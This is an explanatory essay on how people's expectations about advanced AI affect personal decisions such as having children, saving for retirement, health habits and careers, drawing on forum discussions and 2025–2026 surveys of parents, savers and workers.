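Mowshowitz argued for having children as part of his 2023 advice. He could think of only a very small number of people whose work might be important enough to change that advice, and he told readers they weren't among them. He pointed out that people can do only so much creative work in a day, so not all the hours a parent loses would have gone to research. He also thought children give people hope, something to protect, and more credibility with others.

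Others doubt that parenthood makes anyone a better altruist. Wise doesn't really believe the theories that it makes people more productive, especially mothers. A parent who replied to *Tentative reasons you might be underrating having kids* hadn't come to care more about the distant future, and if anything had become more open to helping people now. So a couple who have a child shouldn't expect better work to make up for the lost time.

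Wise considers it valid for a person to decide that some choices are theirs to make even if the work suffers, or to care more about the work than about fulfilment at home. She thinks a norm that treats childlessness as a mark of dedication would be corrosive. The parent who replied to *Tentative reasons you might be underrating having kids* also thought that a movement that disapproved of having children would drive away talented people.

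Parents can recover some of their time by paying for childcare, and Wise suggests spending a lot on it. After talking to about ten parents, one couple on the Effective Altruism Forum planned to use far more outside care than they had grown up with. They had heard of parents who looked after a baby in shifts so that each could sleep for eight hours, and of a mother who took a one-year placement abroad when her second child was six months old. These arrangements suit people with good salaries, including many AI safety researchers.

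### What the parents want

Several people in these discussions thought couples should have a child if they would have wanted one without AI. This advice is hard to apply because some of the reasons people want children depend on how long the world lasts. Kaufman suggests in *Personal AI Planning* that a couple ask how much of their wish for a child is about seeing the child grow up, having grandchildren and being proud of what the child achieves. Someone who mostly wants those things stands to lose more from an early catastrophe than someone who mostly wants to spend time with a toddler.

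The hard part of parenthood also comes early. As an invented example, suppose the pregnancy and the baby's first year or so make the parents worse off by 2 units a year for two years, and each of the next 18 years makes them better off by 1. If the world might end at the worst possible time, just as the hard part finishes, with probability *p*, they can expect to gain

18(1 − *p*) − 4.

This is positive if *p* is below 78%, so it is still slightly positive at Kokotajlo's 70%. His risk is also spread over many years, which raises the value further. But a commenter on *Would you have a baby in 2024* warned that people who expect their child to die will live with far more anguish. If dread spoiled half the pleasure of the good years, the threshold would fall to 56%, and the value at 70% would be negative. Two couples with the same forecast could therefore reasonably choose differently because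 one couple worries more.

These calculations leave out the child's own happiness, and people may also misjudge how having a child would affect theirs. Before having her first child, one mother assumed it wouldn't be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt deeply that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was expecting her second child when she wrote about this. Parents who regret having a child rarely say so publicly, so her account is evidence that the rewards can come early, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

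### Why a child is unlike a pension

Another commenter in the same discussion called having children basically a free bet, because children are wonderful if AI goes well and having had them makes no difference if everyone dies. Kaufman makes the same argument about saving, where it works much better because a pension does nothing for its owner until retirement. A child affects her parents from the start, and she would herself be harmed if everyone died.

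Savers can also compromise. Someone who is half convinced by a scenario can save a fifth less and go back to the old amount when the forecasts change, but a couple either have a child or don't. A saver who has put away too little can make larger payments later, while a couple who wait too long may be unable to have a child, however much they spend.

Doctors usually put a healthy couple's chance of conceiving in a given month at 20% to 25% when the woman is about 30, and at 5% to 10% when she is 40. If every couple had these chances, 93% to 97% would conceive within a year at 30, and 46% to 72% at 40. The real figures are lower because some couples have little chance in any month. Miscarriage also becomes more common with age, ending roughly one in ten known pregnancies around 30 and about one in three in the early forties. IVF makes up for only part of the decline, since it normally uses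 eggs as old as the woman. Men's fertility falls too, but more slowly.

A five-year delay therefore makes little difference to a 25-year-old's chance of having a child, but a 35-year-old who waits that long may never have one. The delay matters more for a couple who want two children. The 34-year-old on LessWrong with an older partner described a wait of three years, but he could already see that it would probably decide whether they had children.

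### Five years of waiting for a better forecast

A hypothetical couple reads *AI 2027* when it comes out in April 2025. She is 33, and they agree to wait five years, until the experts know more. In May, Kokotajlo's guess is 2028. The following January, news reports such as tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* put superintelligence at about 2034, which seems to leave time for a child to reach primary school. If they conceive at once, the baby is born that autumn, just before the forecasters move their estimate back to 2027. If they keep waiting, she has by then lost 20 months of fertility, and they are no surer of the date than when they began.

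The couple should learn more during the rest of the wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. By April 2030 the couple will know whether it happened. But on Erdil's figure, there is about an 80% chance that it won't happen before 2029. His median for full automation is 2040, so they could easily face the same question when she is 38.

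Waiting for better evidence about AI is useful to a couple only if what they learn could change their decision about having a child. If they would have a child even with a 50% chance of catastrophe, they are unlikely to hear a forecast by 2030 that would change their minds, and they should start now. If they would refuse at any risk above 5%, they are also unlikely to hear a forecast that satisfies them, and it would be more honest to treat the delay as a refusal. Waiting makes sense for a couple in between, particularly if the woman is young or if one of them has work on AI risk that is most valuable in the next year or two. They would do well to set a date on which they will decide with whatever evidence they have.

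Fast progress in AI could also be a reason to delay having children. Kaufman mentions that children conceived a few years from now might benefit from embryo selection or genome editing, and good AI might extend fertility. Freezing eggs or embryos before waiting would preserve some chance of having children if medicine advances more slowly, though it is expensive and doesn't guarantee a birth.

Short timelines can also be a reason to have children earlier. *The case for having children sooner* argues that people who want both children and a large impact should consider having them earlier than they otherwise would. A LessWrong member added a reason specific to AI. If the world starts changing very fast, adults will need to pay close attention, and parents of a seven-year-old will have more attention to spare than parents of a newborn. An earlier birth also gives the family more years together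 before anything goes wrong.

### Bringing children up

People who already have children have mostly made small changes. Wise compares herself to a parent in 1750 preparing a child to be a blacksmith or shoemaker when factories were coming. She adds that it would have been premature to stop teaching the trade then, because factories took a long time to replace it. Her children still go to school as usual, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. But she is trying to live a little more as if life might be short, with more hugs and more travel, even when the travel means missing school.

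Wise's approach fits the plan of her husband, Kaufman, to raise their children for a world like the recent past, since missing a week of lessons will hardly harm a child who later needs a degree. Both parents still prepare their children for an ordinary future but give a little more weight to the present, much as a careful saver with short timelines would.

Wise also reports a friend's advice not to let children build their self-image around a future career, because careers may not exist. A commenter on her essay likewise thought it was a bad idea to ask children what they want to be when they grow up. Another parent was teaching his children to build and repair things, skills he expected to stay useful longest, and hoped to leave them enough money and social standing to cope if effort was no longer rewarded. He was planning for a future in which people still control AI but wealth passes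 mostly by inheritance, a possibility most of the other parents didn't discuss.

These parents disagree most about chatbots. Wise keeps her children away from generative AI for now because she thinks the risk of a child falling in love with it or entering some strange state of mind outweighs the benefit of early practice. Another parent kept his children away from image generators so they could still feel proud of a drawing. A third let his eight-year-old use ChatGPT as a mathematics and English tutor, and said the boy loved it. A father of four sons aged 12 to 20 remembered his own parents letting him use a computer from about 1988 without knowing how it would be useful. His current job didn't exist then, and he doubted he could predict his sons' jobs any better.

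Few of these parents say much to their children about extinction. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the risk from his children, but thinks it does no good to tell a child that she may not grow up. Wise's children have heard a little about AI and more about pandemics, but seem more worried about climate change and pandas. One mother on LessWrong recalled that her eight-year-old asked whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. The father said definitely not, because humans wouldn't be extinct as long as the child was alive, but the child replied that this didn't make it any better.

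## How common these life changes are

Much of the evidence on how AI timelines change private lives comes from two online discussions. *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, which began on LessWrong in July 2022, asked about personal decisions rather than altruistic ones such as working on AI safety. Around the end of that year, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how shorter timelines had been affecting people, emotionally as well as practically. About 18 people described their own lives on LessWrong and about ten did so on the Effective Altruism Forum, not counting those who only gave advice or argued about investments.

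| Change in what people did | LessWrong | Effective Altruism Forum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Small (spending, saving, health, hobbies, dating, donations) | 9 | 5 |
| Large (career, country, long-term partner, children) | 4 | 3 |

The sorting is rough because many answers were vague. Those who made large changes included a particle physicist moving into AI safety and someone who got back together with a partner of about ten years. Those who changed nothing had varied reasons. One put the chance of an acceptable outcome at about 94% and thought a broad index fund was enough preparation. Another, a parent of two young daughters, thought a lot about which careers would last, but mostly did nothing and encouraged the girls to pursue whatever they liked.

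### Mood, health and free time

On the Effective Altruism Forum, several people described emotional effects that were larger than any change in their behaviour. One member, whose AI timelines had shortened by about 20 years within a few months, compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis, went to counselling and found antidepressants helpful. Another slept worse than usual for a few months before feeling mostly past the worst of their insomnia. A third spent weeks in a daze after reading a bleak post by Yudkowsky, and recovered partly by reasoning that 20 years still felt like a long time. Some of those who felt worse also had existing insomnia, seasonal depression or other troubles, so AI was probably not the only cause.

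One LessWrong member felt much better, because they had dreaded slow decay in old age and preferred the idea of everyone dying suddenly together. They thought this preference might also explain the appeal of doomsday cults.

Several people took less care of their long-term health. A 34-year-old stopped buying NMN, a supplement taken in the hope of ageing more slowly, because any effect would take decades to notice. A LessWrong member who grinds their teeth leaned against getting a mouth guard, which would be uncomfortable now but prevent damage years later. Both choices fit short timelines, but the mouth guard was a close call. Someone recommended a type that needs wearing only once every week or two after the first week, which would cause so little discomfort that it could be worth having even on short timelines.

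The tooth-grinder also tried worrying less about food, but found that eating too much unhealthy food immediately made them feel worse. They had stopped caring about the risk of dying from Covid or in a car crash, which is harder to justify. Someone whose expected remaining life falls from 50 years to 20 has 60% less to lose in a crash, but still has good reason to wear a seat belt. A member of the other forum was still as interested in longevity as before, especially in case AI development slows down, but thought short timelines made the risks of the stimulant Adderall easier to accept.

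People also brought forward things they had always meant to do. They threw more parties, planned a trip to Thailand and asked out people they had crushes on. One had been very inhibited and was now trying cannabis and alcohol. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* warns that people who think they have very little time may spend, drink or have sex in ways they later regret. Most of the answers describe less risky pleasures, which would be worth having on any timeline.

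The same forecast could lead people to opposite choices, even about a hobby. One LessWrong member began writing short stories because they expected AI to make human writers obsolete very soon and wanted to write while people might still read their work. The Indian doctor who planned to emigrate had also hoped to write, but decided for much the same reason that a novel would be a waste of time.

Another member, a recluse since their teens, was considering leaving their parents' house because they feared dying before 40, but admitted they hadn't left. Much later, they were staying on a friend's organic farm.

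### Why a quarter of the answers isn't a quarter of the readers

Seven of the 28 people who answered made large changes, but the share among everyone who read the questions could be far lower if people who had made such changes were more likely to answer. For example, if 1,000 people read the questions and only 20 (2%) had made large changes, answers from 7 of those 20 and 21 of the other 980 would produce the same split. That split would also be expected if 250 of the 1,000 had made large changes and everyone was equally likely to answer. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because there is no record of the readers who didn't answer.

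A share well below a quarter seems more likely. People who have changed nothing have little to write about, and the questions discouraged them from answering. The question on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about existential terror and coping strategies. ManInSuit, who posted *If you think AGI/superintelligence might be near, how do you deal?* on the general advice site Ask MetaFilter, mostly didn't want to hear reasons to believe that superintelligence wasn't imminent. This put off sceptics, who are the least likely to have rearranged their lives. There may be some bias in the other direction, since people in severe distress may avoid such discussions.

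Most of the answers also date from before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and forecasts have changed a lot since. In February 2025, *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum whether they were living as if they believed that they and everyone they loved might die quite soon. One person asked in reply what that would even look like, though they did try to make altruistic decisions with AGI in mind. A reader of *Til death or the Singularity*, an essay about marriage, wished that more thoughtful people would write about how short timelines had changed their decisions.

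Press profiles are even less representative, because a researcher who has stopped paying into a pension is more newsworthy than one who still pays in. A single case can also produce many articles, as Nate Soares's retirement account did, so someone who vaguely remembers three headlines could easily think that three researchers had stopped saving. Similar stories circulated before AI. One LessWrong commenter believed that many RAND researchers declined to save for retirement during part of the Cold War, but "many" could mean five or fifty people.

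A useful count of these life changes has to include people who didn't make them. Nikola Jurkovic's tally of Boston students includes such people, but it is one person's estimate for one city.

Surveys of effective altruists reach more people. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises answers from roughly 1,850 people to the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey about which problems they think are most important and how the movement should divide its resources. A member can rank AI first and still save for retirement, so these answers don't show how many have changed their private lives. Nor does the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which collected forecasts of when machines will outperform people. The autumn 2026 survey of young mathematicians asked about their chance of staying in the field, but not whether they had left.

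### What parents and savers tell pollsters

Pollsters who question the general public choose their samples more carefully, but they mostly ask about jobs and money. In April 2026 the Harris Poll questioned 921 American parents of school-age children for Credit Karma, a personal finance company owned by Intuit. WSOC-TV's *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids' futures*, an article that Credit Karma itself produced, reports that 78% were changing their financial planning because of concerns about AI's effect on their children's future. This figure includes parents who were only thinking about a change:

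| What parents said | Share | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about my child's career is more stressful because of AI | 69% | Worry |
| I am thinking more about teaching financial independence early | 42% | Thought |
| I am thinking more seriously about building family wealth | 41% | Thought |
| I am rethinking how much we need to save for education | 27% | Thought |
| I am adjusting my expectations about a four-year college | 24% | Changed expectation |
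| I am saving more to give my child a cushion | 34% | Reported action |
| I have already cut what I save for college | 15% | Reported action |

Parents who said they were saving more overall outnumbered those who said they had cut their college savings by more than two to one. Some may have done both by moving money from a college fund into general savings. Moving the money this way fits Anton Korinek's models better than spending it does.

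The 24% who were adjusting their expectations hadn't necessarily given up on college. A parent who had begun to think that training as an electrician might suit their child equally well could have given the same answer. About 29% of all the parents were holding off on some financial changes until their child was older. They made up 38% of the 77% who said something was stopping them from making all the financial changes they wanted.

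Credit Karma sells financial products and has an interest in parents thinking about money. The survey also asked parents to attribute their changes to AI, and a parent who would have taught a teenager to budget anyway could easily agree that AI was the reason.

TIAA, which sells annuities (contracts that can pay an income for life), commissioned a survey of 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 65 in late July. Fore (2026), in *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most*, reports that 51% of Gen Z, the youngest adults, thought AI threatened their ability to save for retirement, compared with 40% of everyone surveyed. Randall (2026), in *Clients fear outliving savings as AI and longevity upend retirement math*, reports that 53% of respondents were more concerned about outliving their savings, while 21% were more concerned about spending too little. Someone who expected the world to end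 by 2030 would worry more about spending too little. A TIAA manager used the findings to recommend annuities, arguing that they keep paying whatever happens with AI.

In June, Thrivent, which sells insurance, investments and financial advice, had the polling company Ipsos survey a representative sample of 2,032 American adults. Thrivent's *Retirement Confidence Holds Steady* (2026) reports that among people who hadn't yet retired, 63% of Gen Z and 59% of millennials expected AI to harm their retirement by reducing the number of jobs, compared with 49% of older people. Of those already retired, 29% said that AI-driven changes to work had harmed their retirement, up from 20% a year earlier, while 70% said that inflation had.

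When researchers ask about retirement in general, AI is much less prominent. EBRI's *2026 Retirement Confidence Survey Finds Americans Less Confident About Retirement* (2026) found that 64% were confident of having enough money to live comfortably in retirement, fewer than the year before. EBRI, a research institute on employee benefits, linked the fall to rising costs and worries about Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes. It surveyed 2,544 Americans aged 25 and over in January, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Transamerica Center for Retirement Studies' *Retirement Security in the United States Is Stuck in the Doldrums* (2026) found that confidence was 66% in both 2020 and 2025, so any large loss of confidence caused by AI in that period must have been offset by something else.

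### How many fear for their jobs

The share of workers who fear losing their jobs to technology depends heavily on what they are asked. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* reports that 27% told Gallup in August 2026 that they worried technology could soon make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier and 13% in 2017. In February, 18% told Gallup they thought it likely that technology would eliminate their jobs within five years, according to LatestLY. In most Gallup surveys, only 3% to 4% think this very likely.

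People are much gloomier about the job market than about their own jobs. WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. But SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* cites a Fox News poll in which 69% of employed voters weren't concerned about losing their own jobs within five years. People who expect AI to replace other workers but not themselves have little reason to change careers.

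In most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as other workers to think they would very likely lose their jobs. Frequent users may have a better idea of what AI can do, and they may also work in the jobs most exposed to it. In August, 34% of workers under 45 were worried about becoming obsolete, compared with 19% of older workers, who have fewer working years left.

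Far fewer people say they have already lost a job to AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% said this had happened to them since 2023, while 6% had moved into jobs created by AI. The poll left out anyone who had been replaced and was still looking for work, so the true share of losses is probably higher.

### Looking for the change in behaviour

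A worried parent may intend to save differently but never do it. To find out whether people act, researchers need records of what they did, such as pension contributions, college enrolments or births. Some of the survey reports mention such records, but none of the figures they give can be traced to AI.

Nuveen's *Job-hugging, raiding savings and putting life on pause* (2026) reports that only about 2% of American workers were quitting their jobs, the lowest rate in a decade. Nuveen, an investment company owned by TIAA, supported a survey of 2,063 full-time workers in which 30% had stopped looking for new jobs in the past five years because they worried about job security. The researchers attributed this to economic uncertainty. Fear of AI could also make people stay in their jobs, but so could fear of a recession, and the quit rate alone can't separate the two. The low rate is still evidence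 against the idea that large numbers of workers are abandoning their careers.

Annuity sales also show what people did. Randall reports that Americans bought a record $464.1 billion of annuities in 2025, 7% more than the year before. It was the fourth record year in a row. The run began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. People who buy an income for life are also preparing for a long life.

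There are too few effective altruists for their choices to show up in national figures. If the roughly 1,850 people who answered the 2024 survey each stopped saving $5,000 a year, the total would be about $9 million, or 0.002% of those annuity sales. Detecting such a change would require a survey of the movement that asked about pensions and children.

If 15% of American parents have really cut their college savings, as Credit Karma's survey suggests, payments into 529 plans should have fallen noticeably, unless other parents paid in more. Any effect on college enrolment will take longer to appear, because the surveyed parents' children will finish high school between 2027 and 2038. Most of these parents have years to change their minds again.

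Births are harder to interpret because the number of births in the United States had mostly been falling since 2007, long before many people had heard of AGI. A further fall therefore wouldn't be evidence that couples feared AI. Researchers would have to compare couples who expect AGI soon with similar couples who don't, and follow both for several years.

If records show a change, fears about work will probably be the cause. The polls asked mainly about jobs, pay and the cost of living, and three-quarters of the parents Credit Karma surveyed also expected AI to create careers that don't exist yet. These parents are preparing their children for a harder job market, while the forum members who stopped saving doubted there would be a retirement to save for.
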